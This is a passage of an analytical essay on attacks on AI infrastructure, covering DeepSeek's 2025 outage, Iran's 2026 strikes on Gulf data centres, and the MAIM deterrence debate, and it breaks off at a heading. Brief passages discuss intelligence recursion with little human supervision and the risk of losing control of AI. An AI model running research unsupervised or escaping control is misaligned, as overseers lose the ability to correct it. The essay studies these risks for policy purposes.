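Open cyberattacks take effect within minutes but usually wear off quickly. On 27 January 2025 DeepSeek restricted new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. Existing users could still log in, and the disruption eased within days.

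QAX, a Chinese security firm that traced some of the attacks to American addresses, said that they began early that month and intensified, and that two botnets (networks of hijacked devices) joined in on 30 January. One of them was RapperBot. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged a man in Oregon with running it as a paid service.

This makes the location of the addresses even less informative, because a customer anywhere could have paid for the attack. People with a possible motive include a competitor, an extortionist or someone who lost money when DeepSeek's success sent American technology shares down. The idea that the US government was responsible gets grade 5.

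Even if a government ordered the attacks, they probably drove away DeepSeek's customers rather than delayed its research, since a laboratory can go on training models while its public website is down. To stop the training, attackers would have to hit the computers or their power and cooling. Attackers can also erase data. NDTV's *Why Iran's drone strikes on data centres signal a new war frontier* reports that Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a Russian data centre with military ties in 2024. A laboratory that keeps offline copies might recover in days, while one without them could lose years of experimental records.

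### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Physical attacks on data centres were mostly hypothetical until the United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Site | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain | Iran |
| 11 March | Data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah, Tehran | Apparently the United States or Israel |
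| 1 April | Amazon site in Bahrain | Iran |
| 6 April | Computing centre of Sharif University of Technology, Tehran | The United States or Israel |
| 18 and 21 July | Site in Askar, Bahrain, that hosts Amazon equipment | Iran |
| 24 July | Amazon site in Zallaq, Bahrain | Iran |

Iranian state media also claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April, according to NDTV.

There is little doubt that the March strikes happened, because Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, described the attacks on its own sites. AWS said drones hit the two UAE sites directly (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). A drone that landed nearby damaged the third site, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data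 centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The disruption lasted more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026).

AWS divides each region into at least three zones, each with one or more data centres, so that the others can take over if one fails. This protected customers in Bahrain until a second zone was disrupted and the whole region went offline. On 1 April an Iranian strike reportedly damaged another Amazon site there. According to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*, the interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack but did not name the company.

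Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in September AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. The company promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027. According to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026), most customers had re-established operations elsewhere from backups or copies of data they could still reach.

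Services recovered much faster than the buildings that housed them. Customers with copies of their data could move to another region, while the Bahrain region still had no reopening date six months after the first strike. An AI developer could move its model and code just as easily, but it would struggle to find tens of thousands of spare chips in one place. Nobody has reported that any of the damaged sites was training a frontier model, so the strikes are a poor guide to how quickly a leading laboratory would recover.

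By July there was little service left to disrupt. ICT Business dates the month's three strikes using Armed Conflict Location and Event Data, a conflict-monitoring group, and says that European satellite images showed damage at both sites. But BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* points out that the region was already offline and that Amazon's status page showed no new impact after the strike on 21 July. The July strikes may still have made rebuilding slower or more expensive.

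### Threats to technology companies and to Stargate

Iran also threatened the companies and their staff. On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, published a list of 18 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. It said that, starting the following evening, it would destroy some of their facilities for every further assassination of an Iranian leader. TAG24's *Iran unveils list of US tech giants to be targeted* reports that the IRGC advised employees to leave their workplaces immediately to save their lives, and Ada Derana's *Iran threatens to target American tech firms if more leaders are killed* (2026) reports that it also told people living nearby to move away.

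The IRGC threatened US tech companies' offices and infrastructure in the Middle East, not in the United States. Quartz's *IRGC threatens US tech companies Middle East* reports that Intel took steps to protect its staff and facilities in the region. Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that the IRGC had earlier named 29 technology sites there as targets.

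Such a warning can interrupt work even if no missile follows, because a company has to decide whether to send people home. It differs from a threat to kill particular AI researchers, because the IRGC told employees to leave, which would make little sense if it had wanted to kill them at work. But the warning would not have protected anyone who stayed.

In a video published on 3 April, an IRGC general threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. According to Small Wars Journal, he said Iran would strike if President Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. There is no public report that Iran has hit the site.

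The cluster is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. In May, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argued in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran had tried and failed to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans. Later reports make that look premature. In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Four said it would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of one campus. Officials were also considering air defences and underground buildings.

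The project's developer, the Emirati company G42, said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not determine whether the changes would delay it. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus but had not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The war is one of several possible reasons. If it did cause a delay, Iran held up the project without hitting the site. Goldman also reports sharply higher insurance costs for data centres, which would affect projects that Iran never mentioned.

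### The strike on Sharif University

On 6 April an air strike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology, Iran's leading engineering university. Its president wrote in an open letter (Sharif University of Technology, 2026) that the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data. *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* (Hearst, 2026) reports damage to buildings that housed an AI centre, where staff had spent two years training Persian-language models. No casualties were reported.

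The university blames the United States and Israel jointly, and Iran's first vice-president blamed the United States. No other country was bombing Iran, so one of the two was almost certainly responsible, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

A student who worked at the AI centre told Hearst that it had no military connection. He may be right about the work he saw, but a student would not necessarily know about every contract. The European Union sanctioned the university in 2012 over agreements with bodies involved in Iran's ballistic missile programme. The sanctions make a military reason for the strike plausible, but they do not show that the computing centre did military work.

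Slowing a competitor in AI is a less likely reason, since Iran's models were nowhere near the frontier. The strike was part of a much wider campaign. The university counted more than 30 damaged educational and academic institutions in five weeks, and the British Society for Middle Eastern Studies counted at least 16 universities and research centres, including a plasma and laser laboratory. Asma Abdi, a researcher at the University of Exeter, told Hearst that the attacks aimed to destroy Iran's technological independence. If so, AI was one of many branches of science targeted.

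### Military use, economic pressure or competition over AI?

Iran gave military reasons for most of its attacks on data centres. After the March strikes, its Fars news agency said Iran had hit the Bahrain site because such centres support enemy military and intelligence work. The IRGC justified its threats at the end of March by accusing American AI and technology companies of helping to track people for assassination. In July it again cited Amazon's work for the US military, though state media also presented one strike as retaliation for an alleged American attack on a nuclear plant under construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026).

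The general claim has some basis, since Kahn reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions. But nobody has shown that the damaged sites did any of this work, and AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim. The military justification for striking those particular buildings gets grade 4.

Economic pressure explains the choice of targets at least as well. The damaged centres served banks and delivery companies, and Iran also attacked refineries and other industry in the Gulf during the same war. In an interview reported on 30 November, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened American companies' data centres under construction in the region if Washington resumed the war. He threatened them because of the money invested in them, and IBTimes UK's *Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century*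 reports that he predicted a US financial crash worse than that of 1929.

There is much less evidence that Iran wanted to win or slow a race over AI. Destroying a cloud region in Bahrain would not bring Iran's own models closer to the frontier, and its threats came with demands about assassinations and power plants, not AI research. Growing investment in AI still made the Gulf more vulnerable, because it put expensive American property close enough for Iran to attack.

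### How long would destroyed compute delay superintelligence?

The United States or China might bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from reaching superintelligence first, a motive Iran apparently lacked. A quantitative model from 2026 estimates that this would cause a delay of about one to five years.

The model uses effective compute, which counts the savings from better methods as well as the number of chips. It forecasts when each country would have enough for superintelligence, then recalculates the date after an attack removes some of that country's chips. It assumes China will have about 9% of the world's AI compute at the time of the attack.

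Destroying data centres alone has little effect in the model, because both countries add so many new chips each year. As a simplified example, suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year and an attacker destroys 90% of it in one day. The country keeps adding chips on its original schedule. In the last column, the attacker also prevents 90% of the planned new chips from ever being used.

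| Time since the attack | Stock compared with the original plan | Behind schedule in chips | Behind schedule if new supply also falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25 months | 25 months |
| One year | 70% | 4 months | 25 months |
| Two years | 90% | 5 weeks | 25 months |

The country also loses research while its chips are missing, so its AI could fall further behind than its stock of chips. But the example explains why the 2026 model finds factories so much more valuable as targets than data centres. Its main results are:

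- Destroying 50% to 90% of existing compute causes only a short delay.
- Destroying the small number of factories that make and package advanced chips can cause a delay nearly ten times longer. This works best early, before the defender has installed most of the chips it needs.
- Attacking both keeps the strikes effective until later, but adds little to the longest possible delay.
- Destroying 90% of new compute every month after such an attack causes the longest delays.

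If started in the last year before superintelligence, none of these attacks delays it by more than three years. A government would have the best evidence of danger at that point, but bombing would have become less effective.

The defender can also make better use of the chips it has left. Its government could give 90% of the surviving compute to the leading laboratory and have it stop serving customers, which would nearly cancel the delay from an attack on both data centres and factories. After an attack on the factories alone, the leading laboratory could even end up with more compute for research than it would otherwise have had.

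An attack on this scale would have to destroy several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons. Goldman counts at least five data centres in the Gulf region that Iran and the United States together had attacked by the summer, and Iran was striking small neighbours at short range. An attack would be even harder for China than for the United States, because China would need to hit more targets much farther from home. China would also damage its own supply of smuggled and rented Nvidia chips if it destroyed the factories in Taiwan that make them.

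The least reliable input is the forecast of how quickly compute produces better methods. The model assumes that AI will do a growing share of the research, so that methods improve very fast near the end, but nobody has measured this effect at such a scale. Losing chips would cause a longer delay than the model predicts if further progress requires many large experiments, and a shorter one if AI researchers can keep finding better methods with a few thousand chips.

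*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that bombing the largest clusters would slow the most advanced projects for a while but could not stop AI progress permanently. Better methods reduce the compute a project needs, and better ways to train across many small sites make large data centres less necessary.

The model probably errs in the other direction about money, because it assumes that the defender pays for new data centres on the original schedule, whatever happens to the old ones. The Gulf's experience suggests that private investors and insurers would hesitate after far smaller attacks. A government could pay instead, but during a war its armed forces would want the same money, electricity and chips.

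## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Iran attacked data centres in a war that had little to do with AI. But the race towards superintelligence could also give states a reason to attack each other's AI projects, and some analysts think the fear of such attacks could restrain the race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this idea, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

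### The argument

The case for MAIM has five premises:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other state, or else it would lose control of its AI and endanger everyone.
2. Rival states will accept neither outcome.
3. They can see such a project coming while there is still time to stop it.
4. They can disable it at a cost they are willing to bear.
5. Governments know all this, so none of them makes the attempt.

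A state could disable a project by covertly tampering with its training runs, openly launching cyberattacks or, as a last resort, firing missiles at its data centres. It would begin with the milder measures. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder, and it is meant to give the other side a chance to back down at each step.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name intelligence recursion as one activity that would clearly justify disruption. In a recursion, a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers, whereas in today's research AI assists people. They think a laboratory that began a recursion could leap far ahead of rivals who had been only months behind, and that it would run a higher risk of losing control because people would hardly be supervising the work.

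### Description and advice

MAIM is partly a description of how states will behave and partly advice on how they should. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper blurs the two, and a supporter who replied under their article conceded that the paper could have been clearer.

According to the description, large AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage, and rivals will use that vulnerability if they feel threatened enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers this a possible default, which states could reach without planning to. The advice is to keep AI projects vulnerable. States should build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, and accept inspections. They should also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a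 rival would see the protection as a drastic escalation.

A government can believe the description and reject the advice. If it expects sabotage, it may well decide to put its data centres underground.

The advice also conflicts with the push for better security at AI laboratories. RAND's level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states, the ones MAIM relies on to carry out the sabotage. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below level 3, which suits MAIM quite well because a determined state could still get in. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* accordingly lists not pursuing level 5 among the policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by contrast, recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a state steals model weights or attacks American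 AI infrastructure. The United States would then be trying to deter attacks that rivals must be able to carry out for MAIM to work.

Delaney is one of the few people to have put odds on the description. He assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
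| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

He describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, the first two claims are enough for that, and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% is the chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States then gives way. Neither figure includes cases in which the threat alone is enough and China never has to act, although that would be MAIM's greatest success. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show that someone can consider each step more likely than not and still think the full sequence unlikely.

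### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, but the two threats work quite differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence |
| When a state carries it out | After the attack | Before the bid succeeds |
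| How it deters | By punishment | By making the bid fail |
| What the threatening state needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | Early knowledge of the project and the means to disable it |
| What happens if it waits too long | It can still retaliate | It may no longer be able to act |

Under mutual assured destruction, a government that is unsure whether an attack has begun can wait, because its submarines would survive and could still retaliate, but under MAIM it could lose the chance to act by waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same contrast in a formal model, where the loser of the race has no credible second strike because the winner dominates it in every field. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, concludes that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being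 able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the official policy.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ and say they used the parallel mainly to explain the idea. They see a closer match in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That precedent is not very encouraging, because two decades of sabotage, killings and bombing have delayed the programme without ending it, and Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

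They also argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since a sabotaged project fails whether or not anyone knows who did it. This is true of stopping a project, but they also want to use early attacks to warn a state that it has crossed a line. A laboratory that mistakes a planted fault for an ordinary bug has received no warning. To deliver one, the saboteur has to reveal itself, at least privately, and then it risks retaliation.

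### Whether superintelligence would be decisive

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any state would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. China has stayed within months of the United States, it could steal the leading model, and nuclear powers could probably protect enough of their weapons to retaliate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that a state seeking lasting dominance would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require several difficult technical achievements.

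The reply is that a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI automates research. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a seven-month lead would give the leader nearly six years' worth of progress at today's pace before its rival could start its own recursion. Whether research can speed up that much is unknown, since experiments need chips and time as well as ideas.

MAIM requires less than this, however, because governments act on what they fear. A government that saw a one in five chance of permanent subjugation might take large risks to avoid it. Even if it didn't believe in lasting dominance, it might act out of fear that the rival would lose control of its AI. The objection is more damaging if governments share it. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, and he reports that neither Washington nor Beijing seems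 to expect one decisive moment.

### Seeing the project in time

Jason Ross Arnold gives the most detailed critique on this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits. Arnold argues that the easiest things to watch, such as chips and data centres, are poor guides to progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had relied on better methods, which satellites can't photograph. A breakthrough may also come faster than an intelligence service can report it, and a service would have to watch many laboratories at once.

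The United States might therefore attack if China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence. It might also miss a new model design and do nothing while China pulled ahead. Arnold adds that watching a rival closely is itself provocative, because the same access lets a spy steal the rival's methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Their framework at least gives states a reason to allow inspections, because rivals can demand them under threat of sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a Californian institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, calls this circular. A state needs a believable threat to get inspections, but it needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

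A state could threaten to sabotage any very large data centre that stays closed to inspectors. It can find such sites from their size and heat without knowing what runs inside. MIRI recognises that threatening assets with no clear link to dangerous work could provide the leverage to secure inspections, but calls such threats unprecedented and expects states to resist what amounts to blackmail.

Deterrence also depends heavily on how long a recursion would take. MIRI thinks it could finish before rivals identified it and responded, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the step from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. An intelligence service with six months could gather more information before deciding what to do, but with two weeks it would have to rely on what it already knew.

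### Where the line lies

A nuclear attack is a single event that both sides would recognise. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no such event, so a state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that AI improves broadly. A model that gets better at programming will usually also get better at AI research, even if its developer only wanted to sell a coding tool.

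Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

Wildeford and Delaney use nearly the same fact against MAIM. They cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack, and ask why China would risk attacking an American AI project. Both arguments are sound, but together they weaken the case for MAIM more than they support it. Vague threats can deter, but the one that protects the power grid probably also protects large data centres, especially if the attacker would have to cut their electricity.

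MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to detect than a recursion and leave more time to react. But this line would also stop much harmless AI development, and governments are less likely to risk a war over a data centre than over an imminent superintelligence.

### Disabling a project without starting a war

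*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), the first major critique from RAND, disputes that states could do the threatened damage at all. In Mazarr's later summary, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are much easier to disable. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

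The two sides of the debate seem to assume different goals for the attacker. An attacker that wants to interrupt one recursion may need to hit only a few sites. One that wants to hold back the whole country must also disrupt the laboratories close behind the leader. RAND's larger target list is more accurate for a delay long enough to matter, although attacking chip factories would shorten the list.

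Cyberattacks would be less provocative, but they probably could not do enough. *Against racing to AGI* observes that even in open wars between states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had a very large effect. MIRI reports that players in two sets of tabletop exercises commonly had the United States and China covertly sabotage each other's AI projects, and that both sides kept advancing, but more slowly. This is weak evidence, because the result of a game depends on what its players and referees believe about sabotage, but it is consistent with the short delays that known cases of sabotage have caused.

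A weaker state might use other means. Clancy and Naugle suggest that it could run information campaigns to inflame local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects that supply them. The supporter who replied to Wildeford and Delaney also counts theft of model weights as sabotage, because it narrows the gap that makes the rival dangerous. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions ranks assassinating AI researchers between unattributed sabotage and missile strikes in severity, though killing them would probably gain China very little time.

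The defender can also make its compute harder to attack by spreading training over many sites or building underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this takes time and money that would otherwise go into research, so the threat slows the defender down even if nobody carries it out. Another argument for the threat's effectiveness is that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre during construction.

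Researchers at RAND draw the opposite lesson. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and protect its AI infrastructure so that rivals would expect to gain little from attacking it, and to promise not to attack China's. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over trying to win or slow the AI race.

*Against racing to AGI* explains why partial protection could be dangerous. If laboratories became nearly immune to hacking but remained exposed to missiles, a frightened rival could choose only between a missile strike and doing nothing. Protection makes an attack pointless only if it also stops missiles, and no country is close to achieving that.

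### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman and colleagues also raise a simpler problem with this kind of deterrence. A state loses its superintelligence project whether it gives up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well try.

Suppose a government thinks its AI project has a 10% chance of surviving sabotage, and values success at 100 times what it would lose if the project failed. The expected gain from going ahead is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1, or 9.1 times that loss, so even sabotage that works nine times out of ten would not deter it. The fear of a wider war might, but then the threat deters by punishment, as nuclear weapons do. MIRI regards this shift from prevention to punishment as one of MAIM's main dangers, because punishment carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

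Hendrycks and Khoja concede that some state might race regardless, but say MAIM would still be useful because the threat would push that state towards safer methods than a recursion, force it to spend on protection, and show everyone else how determined it was. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race and make it less reckless, but making it means giving up much of the original claim that no state would dare to try.

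Deterrence also requires that the people making the decisions know about the threat. *Against racing to AGI* notes that MAIM works only on leaders who already believe in it. In the United States, private companies make many of the important decisions. A company might begin automated research because an American competitor was about to, without giving much thought to China. The American government would have to restrain it, and MIRI suspects that governments may hesitate to do so for fear of losing the race.

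### A report with 60% confidence

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency tells its government with 60% confidence that a rival has begun fully automated AI research. A strike on the rival's data centres would delay the work by a year.

Under Hendrycks and Khoja's framework, the government would first tell the rival what it suspects, demand an inspection and say what it will do if the rival refuses, rather than start with missiles. It could then try covert sabotage or a cyberattack, and would treat continued refusal as further evidence. These steps depend on the recursion taking months. If the agency expected it to take two weeks, the government would have to skip most of them.

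Arnold's critique focuses on the other 40%, the chance that the government is wrong. It might bomb a data centre that serves chatbots, giving the rival strong reason to retaliate and to hide its future work. But Arnold also thinks that missing a recursion could be catastrophic, so his argument doesn't settle whether to strike. It mainly supports improving intelligence and agreeing on a threshold before a crisis begins.

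Mazarr would advise against the strike. If superintelligence comes gradually, there is no single moment when an attack would prevent disaster, and the government would do better to protect its own systems and keep pace with its rival. MIRI's analysis implies that the government has waited too long, since it should have set its threshold for action at chips or large data centres. Wildeford and Delaney would first ask how the rival would respond and whether the strike would delay it by a year.

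A rough calculation shows where the disagreement lies. The highest risk of an equally disastrous war that the government should accept is the product of three probabilities: the agency's confidence, the chance that the research would end in disaster if left alone, and the chance that a year's delay would prevent that disaster. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| | Supporter of a strike | Opponent |
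|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if the research is real and continues | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that a year's delay would prevent it | 50% | 10% |
| Acceptable risk of war at 60% confidence | 15% | 1.2% |
| Acceptable risk of war at 90% confidence | 22.5% | 1.8% |

Better intelligence changes each side's answer by half, but the two sides' answers differ by a factor of more than 12, so even an excellent spy in the rival's laboratory would not make them agree. They disagree about how dangerous automated research is and what anyone could accomplish in a year. The calculation also leaves out the people the strike would kill, and counting them would further weaken the case for the strike.

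A year's delay is most useful if the attacking government has a plan for it, such as negotiating joint limits. Without one, the strike could simply swap the two countries' positions. If the United States leads by seven months and a Chinese attack delays it by a year, China ends up five months ahead, assuming it keeps advancing at its old pace. Washington would then have the same reason to attack that Beijing had before. Delaney similarly argues that the United States would be far more likely to escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. A strike could make sense as part of an offer to stop together, but the rival seems unlikely to accept such an offer in the days after being bombed.

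### What the events of 2026 change

Faster AI-assisted research makes it more plausible that a small lead could become decisive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the central role of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of AI improving itself. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a waiting period before new models help with AI research, which suggests he takes this possibility seriously.

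AI's large and growing share of the research also makes it harder to tell when a laboratory has crossed the line into full automation. Such a laboratory would have stood out when AI did little of the research, but a rival would now have to learn from outside when the last people stopped making important decisions. Anthropic's disclosure in August that it had a stronger internal model shows how much outsiders depend on what companies choose to reveal. Rendall and colleagues also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same programme and reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

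Iran's attacks in the Gulf are mainly evidence about whether states can disable AI projects. They showed that a middling military power can put a small neighbour's cloud region out of service for months, though most customers moved their work elsewhere. No strike is known to have hit the United Arab Emirates' Stargate project, but the country then began considering how to disperse and harden it, which is the response MAIM's critics had predicted.

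None of this shows that the United States or China would attack the other to prevent superintelligence, and their conduct in 2026 suggests that both are still far from doing so. Neither is publicly known to have threatened the other's AI projects with sabotage. In June, Washington put off blacklisting Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions, so it is probably not close to bombing data centres, though it might think differently if it believed that a recursion had begun.

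The United States can also slow China by restricting its access to chips, which carries far less risk than sabotage. China has no equally powerful tool against American AI. If American laboratories pull further ahead, Beijing will have a stronger motive for sabotage than Washington, but it would be attacking a country with a much larger nuclear arsenal.

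## Whether spying and attacks make the competition more or less stable

The more China expected to lose by falling behind in AI, the more reason it would have to sabotage American AI. Stealing American technology can reduce that loss, so the theft that Washington is trying to stop might make a Chinese attack less likely. But theft would also shorten the American lead, which would leave American laboratories less time to test their models.

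### Stability against attack and against haste

The competition is stable against attack if neither state expects to gain by attacking the other's AI programme, and stable against haste if neither expects to gain by skimping on safety. The same act can make it more stable in one sense and less stable in the other. Suppose Chinese spies copy enough American methods to cut the US lead from eight months to three. Beijing then has less reason to bomb US data centres, but an American laboratory that had planned four months of safety testing can no longer finish it and stay ahead. Sabotage can do the reverse, since wrecking a reckless rival's training run might prevent an accident but would give the rival a reason to retaliate.

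People who disagree about racing to develop AI often worry about different kinds of instability. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps, who is mostly concerned with attack, argues that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because competitors already skimp on safety and security. He also warns that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

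### When a preventive attack pays

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Suppose two states each hold 50 of 100 units of power, and one expects to fall to 20 because of its rival's AI. If it attacks the rival's AI programme, it prevents that fall but loses 20 units through retaliation and lost trade. That leaves it with 30, so it is better off attacking. If its spies can copy enough of the rival's work for it to keep 35 without an attack, it no longer gains by attacking.

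| Situation | Power if it waits | Power if it attacks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spying | 20 | 30 | Attack |
| Spying lets it keep 35 | 35 | 30 | Wait |
| Spying also halves the cost of an attack | 35 | 40 | Attack |
| No spying, and the attack works half the time | 20 | 15 on average | Wait |

The first two rows are based on four assumptions: the attack always works, it stops the rival permanently, the state knows all these numbers, and the two states can't strike a bargain instead. If an attack can fail, the state may use up 20 units on it and still fall to 20, which leaves it with nothing. Attacking is then the better choice only if the chance of success is above two in three. An attack that only delays the rival is also worth less, because the state still falls later.

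The third row is the most worrying for anyone who thinks espionage makes the competition more stable. Spies who copy a laboratory's methods may also learn which buildings, power lines or computers it can't do without. If that makes an attack easy enough, spying could restore the motive to attack that it had removed.

Theft can also give the leader a reason to attack. In the example, theft leaves the leader with 65 units instead of 80, so it would gain from attacking if this stopped the theft and it lost less than 15 units in the attack. In practice it would probably try better security and sanctions first, since it would lose much less from these than from a war.

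A state that relies on theft also benefits from its victim's progress, and an attack would destroy the research it was copying. In the same collection, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. Mueller also points out that states with a motive for war are often deterred from acting on it.

The effect of spying on stability also depends on what the spies report. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, describe an earlier model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state gets unreliable reports about a weaker state's weapons programme. In this model, the programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does. Good intelligence should therefore calm a state if its rival is years from superintelligence,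 but alarm it if the rival is weeks away.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Game theorists have mostly studied how competition leads AI developers to rush. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

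A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, a team that leads by 0.4, with an enmity of 0.5, chooses a safety level of 0.8. The second team could win by cutting its own safety level to just below 0.4, which would give it a 40% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it gets an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.4, so it has no reason to gamble. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would try to overtake it.

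Suppose theft halves the lead to 0.2 and changes nothing else. The leader's safety falls to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 60%. This is the clearest version of the argument that theft takes away the leader's room for caution.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The table uses their formulas for two teams. "Skill" is the highest capability a team can draw, so a higher number means that capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

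| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with enmity 1, skill 2 | Chance of disaster with enmity 0.5, skill 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

If both sides spy successfully, each goes from knowing only its own capability (the middle row of the table) to knowing everyone's (the bottom row). This makes the race more dangerous between bitter enemies (the first column) and safer between milder rivals (the second). Teams take risks when they are weak if they know only their own capability, and when they are close in capability if they know everyone's.

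In this model, a team with even a tiny advantage is certain to win, and the teams choose their safety level only once. They also can't steal from or attack each other, so halving the lead only imitates the effect of a theft.

### When a small lead is not decisive

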